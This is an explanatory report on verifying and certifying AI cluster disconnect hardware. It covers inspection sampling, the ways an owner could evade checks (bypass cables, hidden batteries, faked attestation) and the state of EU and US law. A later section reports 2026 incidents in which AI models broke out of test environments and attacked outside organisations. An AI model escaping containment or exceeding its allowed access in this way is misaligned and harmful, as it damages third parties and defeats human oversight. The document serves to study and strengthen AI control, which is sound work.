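IEC 62443 fits the unit's controller best, because it was written for industrial control equipment. Several companies that certify functional safety also issue certificates under it, for components, whole systems or a manufacturer's development process. Its four security levels range from protection against casual or accidental violations (level 1) to protection against skilled, motivated attackers with extensive resources (level 4). From level 2, embedded devices need physical tamper resistance and detection, and from level 3 they must also report tampering attempts. These security levels (SL) are easy to confuse with safety integrity levels (SIL), but a controller could be certified to SIL 3 without having any security level.

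A security certificate mainly shows that competent people looked for weaknesses for a limited time and resolved the ones they found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the record of hardware security features as mixed at best. Its examples include a graduate student who in 2020 broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. It also cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Some products have improved, and the paper notes that an up-to-date iPhone has become much harder to break into. A valve certified in 2020 has about the same failure modes in 2026, but a security module may have a publicly known weakness by then. The owner therefore needs a way to learn of new vulnerabilities and fix them between certifications, and safety engineers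 have to assess each fix because it changes the firmware.

### Security standards for AI data centres

None of those schemes covers a whole AI site. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most widely used data centre security standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls still apply. It identifies several gaps, including the lack of inspection and enforcement points in AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists anti-tamper hardware and the verification of computing workloads among its unsolved problems.

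Several organisations are now writing new standards. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at the US standards institute NIST (2026) listed talks on a RAND standard called SL3, a framework from the US government's AI standards centre, and SL5 (Security Level 5). SL5, the most demanding level on a scale that RAND proposed in 2024, is meant to protect AI systems against top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers.

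Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a preliminary draft in March. It adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and several of them concern physical hardware:

- The organisation tests a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. The testers check that the chips refuse unsigned firmware, produce valid attestations, and keep the host computer out of protected memory.
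- Inspectors examine critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.
- Accelerators that handle the most sensitive models have tamper protection wherever data exists unencrypted, including the computing cores.
- The organisation keeps an inventory of its suppliers and what each one provided, and has procedures to detect counterfeit parts.
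- Links between sites pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, each certified to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3.

The last requirement guards against common cause failures.

Hardware that meets all of these requirements may not be available yet. Thiergart and colleagues say that the makers of current commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, and that adding the missing security features takes years. Their target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029.

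SL5 also has a different purpose from an inspection of AI control hardware, because it is meant to help a company protect its models from outsiders. The draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the facility. That makes sense for keeping spies out, but it gives a regulator little assurance that the company has not bypassed its own disconnect unit. The draft also doesn't yet include measures specific to misaligned AI, which Thiergart and colleagues expect to address in later versions. A regulator could reuse many of the technical checks if someone independent of the company did them.

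### What inspectors would check

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for a government that doesn't trust a data centre's owner. The layers would check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of chips for months. One layer relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to record a sample of the data passing between chips and the other to measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. They want each layer to detect violations without the others, so that an owner would have to evade all six.

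Physical inspection supports several of these layers. The separate devices would sit in tamper-evident enclosures, and inspectors would routinely open a random sample. Inspectors could also follow a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction to check that nobody is collecting them for a secret data centre, though chips already sold are harder to trace.

For a site with a disconnect unit, an inspection might include these checks:

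| Check | What inspectors do | Example of a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory against declaration | Compare serial numbers, chip counts and locations with the owner's list | A row of servers that isn't on the list |
| Seals and enclosures | Compare seal numbers and photographs with the last visit | A seal with the right number but a different surface pattern |
| Unrecorded equipment | Trace power and data lines from end to end | A battery connected downstream of the breaker |
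| Sampled components | Take a few parts to a laboratory and compare them with reference parts | A controller board with an extra component |
| Attestation records | Check firmware versions, settings and gaps in the reports | A supervisory time limit of sixty seconds instead of ten |

Each check covers something that the others miss. For example, the inventory could match even if a battery keeps the computers running after the breaker opens. Inspectors can also compare independent measurements. If the declared servers can draw at most 10 MW but the meter on their supply reads 12 MW, inspectors need an explanation for the extra 2 MW.

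The more inspectors take on trust, the less confidence such a visit gives. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four *AI Assurance Levels* for independent audits of AI companies. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. According to Ansari, this top level includes short-notice visits, hardware attestation, destructive tests on sampled hardware, and continuous monitoring.

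Brundage and colleagues say the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Ansari nevertheless rates physical inspection as currently deployable. Both can be right, because inspectors can already walk into a data centre, count servers and check seals, but nobody can yet guarantee that they would catch a determined owner with thousands of altered or undeclared chips. The disconnect unit is far simpler to inspect than a frontier AI company, so its inspection might reach a high level of assurance sooner.

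Inspectors need access to a data centre to check its hardware for tampering. *Guillotine* (2025), a computer science paper on containing dangerous AI models, calls for laws requiring in-person audits.

### How many enclosures to open

Inspectors can't open everything at a large site, so they need to know what a sample is worth. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 sealed server enclosures and someone has altered 10 of them. The inspectors choose n enclosures at random. The chance that the first altered enclosure is outside the sample is (1,000 − n)/1,000. Given that, the chance for the second is (999 − n)/999, and so on down to the tenth. The chance of missing all ten is the product:

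P(miss) = (1,000 − n)/1,000 × (999 − n)/999 × … × (991 − n)/991

With n = 258, this comes to just under 5%, so the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one altered enclosure. A sample of 257 just falls short. The number needed depends heavily on how many enclosures the owner has altered:

| Altered enclosures out of 1,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
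| 1 | 950 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 100 | 29 |

Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread alteration but poor at finding a single case. Before choosing a sample size, inspectors have to decide how much alteration would be dangerous. If each enclosure holds eight chips, ten enclosures hold 80, which is far too few to train a frontier model but might be enough to run copies of an existing one. A small sample could be enough for an inspector enforcing a limit on training, but not for one who wants to prevent any uncontrolled copy of a dangerous model from running.

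If the share of altered enclosures stays the same, the size of the site has little effect on the sample needed. With 1% altered, inspectors need to sample about 300 enclosures at a site with 100,000, barely more than at a site with 1,000. But if the number altered stays at ten, they need to sample nearly 26,000 at the larger site.

All of these figures assume that inspectors recognise every alteration they see, which is the weakest assumption in the calculation. If they recognise only half, the sample of 258 has a 75% chance of success instead of 95%, and restoring the 95% chance would require opening more than 500 enclosures. With a single altered enclosure, even opening all 1,000 would give only a 50% chance. Better training, clear reference photographs and laboratory tests may therefore improve detection more than a larger sample would. An organiser could measure the recognition rate by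 having a separate team harmlessly alter a few enclosures before a practice inspection.

The figures also assume that the owner can't predict the sample. The inspectors should draw it on the day of the inspection, after the owner has handed over the declaration, and open the chosen enclosures soon afterwards.

Smaller, more frequent visits can detect tampering about as reliably as one large visit. If inspectors open a fresh random sample of 26 enclosures every month, each visit has a 23% chance of catching at least one of the ten altered enclosures. Over twelve visits the chance rises to 96%, as long as the alterations stay in place all year. The inspectors open 312 enclosures instead of 258, but they might discover the tampering in the first month.

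Inspectors usually do not need to sample disconnect units. A hall might have one unit, or a few if several tenants share the hall, so inspectors can examine every unit on every visit. This is a practical advantage over controls built into the chips, which would require verifying thousands of devices at a site. Tracing all the cables that could carry power or data around the disconnect unit will probably take longer than examining the unit.

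### Attestation or visits

Remote attestation looks cheaper than sending inspectors, because chips could report their firmware without anyone travelling. Every chip could report every minute, more often than an inspector who visits four times a year. Thiergart and colleagues want a remote party to be able to check these reports without trusting the host computer.

Attestation depends on the hardware that produces it. Baker and colleagues regard secure start-up, in which a chip runs only approved system software, as a requirement for verification inside chips. They add that unless this feature is tamper-proof, inspectors have to make random visits to check whether someone has interfered with it. These visits help make the attestation believable. Inspectors can also find things that no chip can report, such as a bypass cable or a server missing from the inventory.

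On-chip attestation compares less favourably when the chip's owner is the suspected attacker. The same chip does the work and produces the evidence about it, the owner controls the building, and the inspectors may not trust the manufacturer. Flaws in the hardware often can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues give the example of 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each, which would cost $120 billion to replace. They think separate monitoring devices would be easier to secure, because manufacturers can design them for security alone and add them to existing chips. However, these devices measure less precisely, and accurate monitoring might require one per chip, or millions worldwide.

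An inspectorate could use attestation to decide which sites to visit. If a disconnect unit stopped reporting, or reported an unapproved firmware version, an inspector would visit the site within days. The remaining visits would stay random, because otherwise an owner who could fake the reports would never be inspected.

A site that follows the SL5 draft may have no external connections on its main network, in which case an outside control room couldn't query the accelerators directly. Inspectors would have to read the records on site, or the owner and the inspectorate would have to agree on an exception. The disconnect unit has its own lines and controller, so it could report without opening a path into the protected network.

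### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Proposals for AI inspections often use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA checks that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Ansari lists the agency's main methods as accounting for declared material, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. These methods support one another, much as Baker's layers are meant to. For example, cameras and seals cover the time between inspections.

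The IAEA also defines how much diversion matters. Its *significant quantity* for each material, such as 8 kg for plutonium, is roughly the amount with which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, and inspectors can plan their samples around it. AI chips have no agreed equivalent, and any figure would soon need revising because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing.

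Other differences make AI harder to inspect than nuclear material. A finished training run may leave no physical trace in the building, unlike uranium enrichment, which leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth years later. Diverting plutonium means moving it, but an owner can switch a declared chip to a forbidden use without touching it. An inventory of chips is therefore less useful than an inventory of plutonium unless inspectors also have some evidence of how the chips were used. This is why Baker and colleagues want to record data traffic and power use.

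On the other hand, advanced chips come from very few factories and can carry serial numbers. The disconnect unit is also closer to the nuclear case than a chip is, because its most important properties are physical, so a seal can protect them and an inspector can see them.

The IAEA works with the consent of states and has no power to switch off a reactor. Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own inspections. An AI inspectorate should expect to learn of some violations this way too, and would need a procedure for acting on such tips.

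### Confidentiality and the number of inspectors

AI companies have good reason to worry that an inspector with access to the servers might steal a model worth billions of dollars or plant something in the hardware. The SL5 draft requires companies to continuously escort anyone without the highest internal clearance in the protected areas and log everything they do. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors have worked with escorts for decades. Escorts are acceptable as long as they can't choose which enclosures the inspectors open or delay inspections for hours.

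Inspectors can also limit what they learn. They don't need to read a model's weights to check a seal, and a test of a confidential system can return only a pass or fail. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the design of any monitoring device, and that the owner be able to scan the devices and take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions. Brundage and colleagues propose that some of the auditors view the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements. These arrangements reduce the risk of theft, but each restriction also leaves the inspectors with less evidence. If they can't watch a test, for example, they have to rely on the equipment that ran it to report the result correctly.

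The disconnect unit is again easier to inspect. It contains no model weights or training data and can be in a separate room with its own door, so an owner can hardly cite trade secrets as a reason to keep inspectors from seeing it. Tracing the cables requires access to the server halls, but not to anything stored on the servers.

Ansari's main objection to physical inspection is that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. If two inspectors working together need 20 minutes per enclosure, checking a sample of 258 at one site takes them 86 hours, or about eleven working days. Inspecting 100 such sites four times a year would take about 69,000 hours of inspectors' time, the work of roughly 43 full-time people, not counting travel, laboratory work and reports. Raising the sample to 950 would require almost 160 people. An industry that spends billions of dollars on single data centres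 could afford even that. Recruiting the inspectors may be harder, since they must understand AI hardware well enough to recognise an alteration, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

A large site with 100,000 chips, eight to an enclosure, has 12,500 enclosures. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered enclosures, inspectors would have to open about 3,200, which would take one pair more than six months. The inspectorate could send ten pairs, or accept that it will reliably find only larger violations and leave the smaller ones to whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start on short notice because they need no new technology. They warn that these methods may become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineers' work, since fewer people could then notice a violation. For now, a person still has to install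 the bypass cable, and a technician asked to do it could report it long before the next inspection.

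## What the law requires today

An inspector who wanted to examine a disconnect unit would need a legal right to enter the building, and the cluster's owner would need a legal duty to have a unit there in the first place. No law in the European Union or the United States appears to create that duty. Both regulate similar-looking equipment, or soon may, and it is easy to confuse three cases:

- *AI as a safety component.* A camera and a neural network stop a saw when a hand comes near the blade. From 20 January 2027, EU law will require an outside assessment of some components like this.
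- *Hardware that protects people from an AI-driven machine.* A light curtain cuts a robot's power when someone walks through its beams. It contains no AI, even if a neural network steers the robot. Its manufacturer already has to assess it before selling it in the EU, but needs an outside body only in some cases.
- *Hardware that controls a general-purpose model.* A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks and run inside many products. The disconnect unit is meant to stop a cluster that runs one. Neither certification nor inspection of such hardware is compulsory.

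### When AI counts as a safety component

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, puts most of its requirements on *high-risk* AI systems. These include AI systems that are safety components of a product EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation, amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A safety component is a part of a product or of an AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The amendment added that a component fulfils a safety function only if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property, as the comparison in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

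The provider, which is the company that develops the AI system or sells it under its own name, determines that purpose. Lawmakers thought the old definition might cover too much, so the amended Act excludes AI that only adds convenience, improves efficiency or checks quality for reasons unrelated to safety. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is still covered, even if the company calls it a convenience. The definition probably excludes a neural network that decides which lift goes to which floor, but it includes one that decides whether the doors are clear.

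Suppose a manufacturer sells a chemical reactor pressure trip that uses a neural network instead of a fixed limit of 10 bar. The network would be a safety component of pressure equipment, and probably high-risk under the AI Act. An ordinary trip with a fixed limit contains no AI, so the Act doesn't apply to it.

The disconnect unit may be a "safety component" in the Act's terms without its manufacturer having any duty as a result. The definition includes a component that fulfils a safety function for an AI system, which seems to describe the unit. But only an AI system can be high-risk, and the unit has no AI in it. A computing cluster isn't on the Act's list of regulated products either.

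The Act could treat an AI monitor that sends the stop command differently, because a separate list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. One example in the recitals is a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The monitor could be high-risk if the data centre counted as critical infrastructure and the monitor's purpose was to protect people. Its provider would then have to document and test it under the Act, while the manufacturer of the breaker would not.

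### Conformity assessment and its dates

How a high-risk AI system is assessed depends on why it is high-risk. If the AI is inside a regulated product, the manufacturer follows the procedure in that product's own law, and the same assessment covers the AI Act's requirements. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses. One is critical infrastructure, where the provider checks its own system without an outside body. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessment by a notified body.

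Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow *harmonised standards*, which are European standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. The EU kept this option in its 2026 amendments and made clear that adding an AI safety component does not by itself require a manufacturer to hire a notified body. But the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the European Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers cannot use the option until those documents exist, and lawmakers gave the delay in producing them as a main reason for postponing the rules.

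The requirements for the separate list of high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A manufacturer that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A neural-network pressure trip that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without an assessment under the AI Act, although the product's own safety law would still apply to it.

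This exemption gives manufacturers a reason to launch early and then avoid changes. That is a problem for safety equipment, because manufacturers should correct any systematic fault they discover. A small correction would probably not count as a significant design change, but retraining a neural network might.

### Notified bodies for AI

A certifier needs a designation under the AI Act to assess high-risk AI, even if it is already a notified body for lifts or medical devices. The 2026 amendments list codes that define what each body may assess. Some codes refer to the product law and others to the technology, such as AI that processes images or AI that learns from its environment. One code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. No code covers a breaker, a relay or any other hardware without AI, so a notified body couldn't certify the disconnect unit under the AI Act even at the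 manufacturer's request.

Probably only a small number of bodies have been designated so far. The amendments don't give a figure, but lawmakers complained that member states had been slow to set up their assessment arrangements. The Commission publishes the current list in NANDO, its online database of notified bodies.

To fill the gap, the European Union lets existing notified bodies assess AI in the products they already handle, provided that a national authority has checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe their power to assess AI in the meantime as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If so, it will expire about six months before the requirements for AI in products take effect, and bodies that apply only at the deadline may still be waiting for designation when manufacturers need them.

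### The duty to allow a stop

Article 14 of the AI Act contains the closest thing in EU law to a general off-switch requirement. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to halt the system in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

Article 14's mention of a safe state will be familiar to functional safety engineers, but the article leaves out the rest of a safety function's specification. It has no time limit, no required probability of failure and no proof test. The rules for emergency stops on machines are much more specific, down to how someone must reset the button. A software command could satisfy Article 14 even if it runs on the same computers as the AI.

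The duty also applies only to high-risk systems, and not until December 2027 or August 2028. A general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system. If a company builds one into a system that controls a city's water supply, Article 14 requires that system to have a means of interruption, but the article does not apply when a developer runs the same model on a research cluster.

One reasonable argument for keeping Article 14 this vague is that a medical image classifier and a traffic controller need different kinds of stop, and harmonised standards can add the details later. But a standard on human oversight may focus on what the operator sees and understands, and leave out how reliably the stop works. Unless the standard sets reliability targets, a provider could comply with an untested stop button.

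### Machinery and self-evolving components

Since July 2026, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The Omnibus moved the subject to machinery law because manufacturers had complained of overlapping laws. The Machinery Directive applies until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) replaces it.

The directive has no category for AI. Both the directive and the new regulation let a manufacturer assess a light curtain or an ordinary safety controller itself if it fully applies harmonised standards.

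The Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment for six categories of higher-risk products, according to a European Parliament summary. Vehicle lifts are one category. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2023) lists another as "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The manufacturer can choose to have a notified body examine a sample of the design, approve and regularly audit the company's whole quality system, or verify each unit separately.

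It is unclear how many products count as "self-evolving". The saw's camera might use a neural network that the manufacturer trained and then froze before sale. A narrow reading excludes this network because it doesn't evolve after the sale, while a broader reading includes it because machine learning produced its behaviour. The narrow reading would exclude most safety products with neural networks, since few manufacturers would let a safety function go on learning in a customer's workshop. It would exclude even a network that misses hands in dark gloves, a fault that could injure someone whether or not the network is still learning. A manufacturer who wants to avoid a dispute should plan for assessment by a notified body.

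Annex III of the regulation already has some requirements for self-evolving behaviour. For example, a self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be able to record data on safety-related decisions. The European Union has told the Commission to add further requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and human oversight. These must apply by 2 August 2028, about 18 months after the regulation itself starts to apply. Until then, assessors have to work from the existing requirements and any harmonised standards for the AI Act that have appeared.

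These complications don't apply to most hardware that protects people from an AI-driven machine. A robot's emergency stop, light curtain and safety relay contain no AI, and the manufacturer assesses them under the ordinary machinery rules, whatever controls the robot. Once the hardware is installed, EU rules on work equipment require employers to have it inspected periodically if wear or exposure could make it dangerous.

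The disconnect unit falls outside these rules as well. In the European Union, machinery law covers equipment with moving parts and a drive, and it excludes information technology equipment and low-voltage switchgear that the rules on electrical products already cover. The unit would need a CE mark under those electrical rules, and its manufacturer could declare conformity itself. The electrical rules deal with hazards such as electric shock, so a buyer would learn little from the CE mark, as from an American testing laboratory's mark, about whether the breaker opens on command.

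### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Companies that provide such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

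The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model by sending it requests through the company's interface or by examining the model's source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If the results raise serious concerns, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, and can restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

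These powers extend to physical hardware in one respect. Article 55 requires a company to provide adequate cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk and for its "physical infrastructure". The Commission could therefore ask who can enter the server halls and how the company protects its chips from tampering. But this duty is about keeping attackers out, so a company could comply with it and still have no dependable way to stop its own model.

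The Commission might be able to require a disconnect unit under its power to demand risk reduction, because the Act doesn't limit such measures to software. It would first need to show a serious concern about a particular model, and the company would probably offer a cheaper measure. A recall wouldn't have the same effect, because it takes a model off the EU market but the developer could keep running it for its own research on the same computers.

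The Commission also has no explicit power to inspect a site to check a general-purpose model. In July 2026, the European Union gave the AI Office the power to carry out on-site inspections, but only for AI *systems*, the finished applications that people use. The power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for AI in critical infrastructure and in regulated products.

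During such an inspection, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. National law may require them to get a judge's permission first. If a company refuses, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day.

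These are substantial powers, and an inspectorate for AI control hardware would need similar ones, but today they would be of limited use for that purpose. Officials could visit a data centre in Ireland that runs a developer's chatbot and ask an engineer how the company shuts it down. If the engineer said the company has no independent breaker, that would not be an admission of breaking any specific rule. If the data centre were in Texas, the officials could not enter it.

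### Whether the research exemption covers test environments

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of whether the AI Act applies inside a laboratory. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

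The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

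In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the legal question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach on this ground. Both incidents happened during tests, so on a plain reading the exclusion applies.

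The Commission has at least two possible replies. The first, which seems weak, is that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models attacked a real company. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The developers had set up a contained test, and nobody intended the models to attack Hugging Face or anyone else.

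The better reply relies on Article 55, which requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If development were entirely exempt, it is hard to see why lawmakers mentioned it in Article 55. The companies could answer that the article applies only once a model is on the market, and that it then requires them to look back at how they developed it.

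Much may depend on which models escaped. If a company was testing a version of a model it already sold in the EU, it could not easily argue that the testing came before the sale. The case for the exclusion is much stronger if the company had never released the model.

The outcome matters for disconnect hardware because some of the clusters that most need it run unreleased models. A developer's newest model is often its most capable, and its staff know the least about how it behaves. If the exclusion covers all testing before release, the Commission can't require any particular safeguard at that stage, including a reliable way to disconnect the cluster from the network. Other laws, such as those against computer intrusion, would still apply, but only after the damage is done.

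### Shutdown requirements in American law

American federal law doesn't seem to require hardware that stops an AI model, and there are still legal obstacles to cutting a data centre's grid power. Federal workplace rules require guards on dangerous machines, whether an AI or an ordinary program controls them. The closest thing to a compulsory disconnect for a cluster is the emergency power-off control in the National Electrical Code, but many data centres can avoid installing one.

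The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying advanced AI systems. The programme's evaluators would study what a model can do, which takes different skills from checking whether a circuit breaker opens.

States have come closer to requiring a shutdown capability. In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models, before they began training, to be able to fully shut down every copy under their control. It would also have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the shutdown requirement.

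The bill that became Montana's 2025 act, SB 212, originally required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The last page of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) still shows the words "requiring shutdown capabilities" struck through in the bill's title, so a plain-text copy without the strike-through looks as if the requirement had survived.

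In its current form, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires only that the operator write a reasonable risk management policy. The operator writes the policy after deploying the system and must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan the operator has already prepared under federal requirements is enough. The section doesn't mention a shutdown, a test, a certificate or an inspector. An operator might include all of these in the policy but could comply without any of them.

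The rest of the act could make a disconnect requirement harder to introduce. If Montana or one of its counties restricts the private use of computing for lawful purposes in a way that infringes rights to property and free expression, the restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A rule requiring a disconnect unit in every large cluster might fail that test if a court thought a software stop would be enough. A rule limited to clusters that control a power station would be more likely to pass. The act doesn't bind the federal government.

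### The Chip Security Act

Congress is much closer to requiring controls on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to prevent smuggling, especially to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026. The vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

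Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, described that plan in July. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip export bills, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The text includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). As of 8 December, the defence bill was not yet law.

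The committee's version from March would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a *chip security mechanism* on exported AI chips. Despite its name, the mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certifications by an American company that it still controls all the chips
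- location checks through a trusted server
- other mechanisms that the Secretary approves

The act could create the first compulsory physical inspections of AI hardware, or none, depending on which option the Commerce Department chooses. An audit requires someone to visit the site, but a company can certify its own chips without a visit.

Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the location checks are feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster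 said they never put it in writing. A supporter's memory of a conversation isn't strong evidence, but Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about it. The bill's March text requires only techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. This limit meets part of the industry's objection, but it could also let companies avoid stronger protection that would take another year to develop.

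In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. A buyer who knows the date could bring diverted chips back for the count or move incriminating equipment out. The criticism is sound, but the Commerce Department could address it without new legislation by choosing the dates at random and giving little notice. Rehman also thinks a year is too long given the pace of AI progress, though the department may act sooner.

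Even the strictest option would not stop an AI system. The mechanism has to reveal whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden country, but the March text doesn't require a diverted chip to switch off. The requirement also leaves out chips that stay in the United States, where many of the largest clusters are.

### Requirements by jurisdiction

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Certifier" means whoever must assess the hardware or system before use.

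| Jurisdiction and law | What it covers | Certifier | Inspection duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, machinery law | Light curtains, safety controllers and similar devices without AI | Manufacturer if it fully applies harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | Employers must inspect equipment that could deteriorate dangerously | In force; new regulation from 20 January 2027 |
| EU, Machinery Regulation | Self-evolving safety components | Notified body | Regular audits of the manufacturer under one of three procedures | 20 January 2027; further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
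| EU, AI Act | AI safety components in other regulated products, such as lifts | Depends on the product's own law | Authorities may inspect, at no fixed interval | 2 August 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | AI safety components in critical infrastructure | Provider | Authorities may inspect, at no fixed interval | 2 December 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Physical infrastructure of models with systemic risk, for cybersecurity only | None | None | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
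| US, Chip Security Act | Exported AI chips | Not settled | On-site audits are one option | Not yet law; requirement due within a year of enactment in the March text |
| Montana, Right to Compute Act | No hardware; a risk policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure | None | None | In force since 2025 |
| EU and US | Disconnect unit for an AI cluster | None | None | No date set |

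## Whether functional safety certification can carry over to AI control hardware

Although no law seems to require a certificate for a disconnect unit today, an insurer, a customer or a future law could. A certifier might then try to treat the unit like the reactor's pressure trip. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Engineers can specify the hazardous event that the hardware guards against.
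2. Someone can set a tolerable frequency for that event, and engineers can estimate how often the hardware will have to act.
3. Engineers know how often the hardware's components fail.
4. The installed system stays as it was when the certifier assessed it.
5. A competent, independent certifier has access to the hardware and its surroundings.

If all five premises hold, a certificate for the unit means about as much as a certificate for the trip. The second is the weakest, and the fourth takes the most work to satisfy.

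### Specifying the hazardous event

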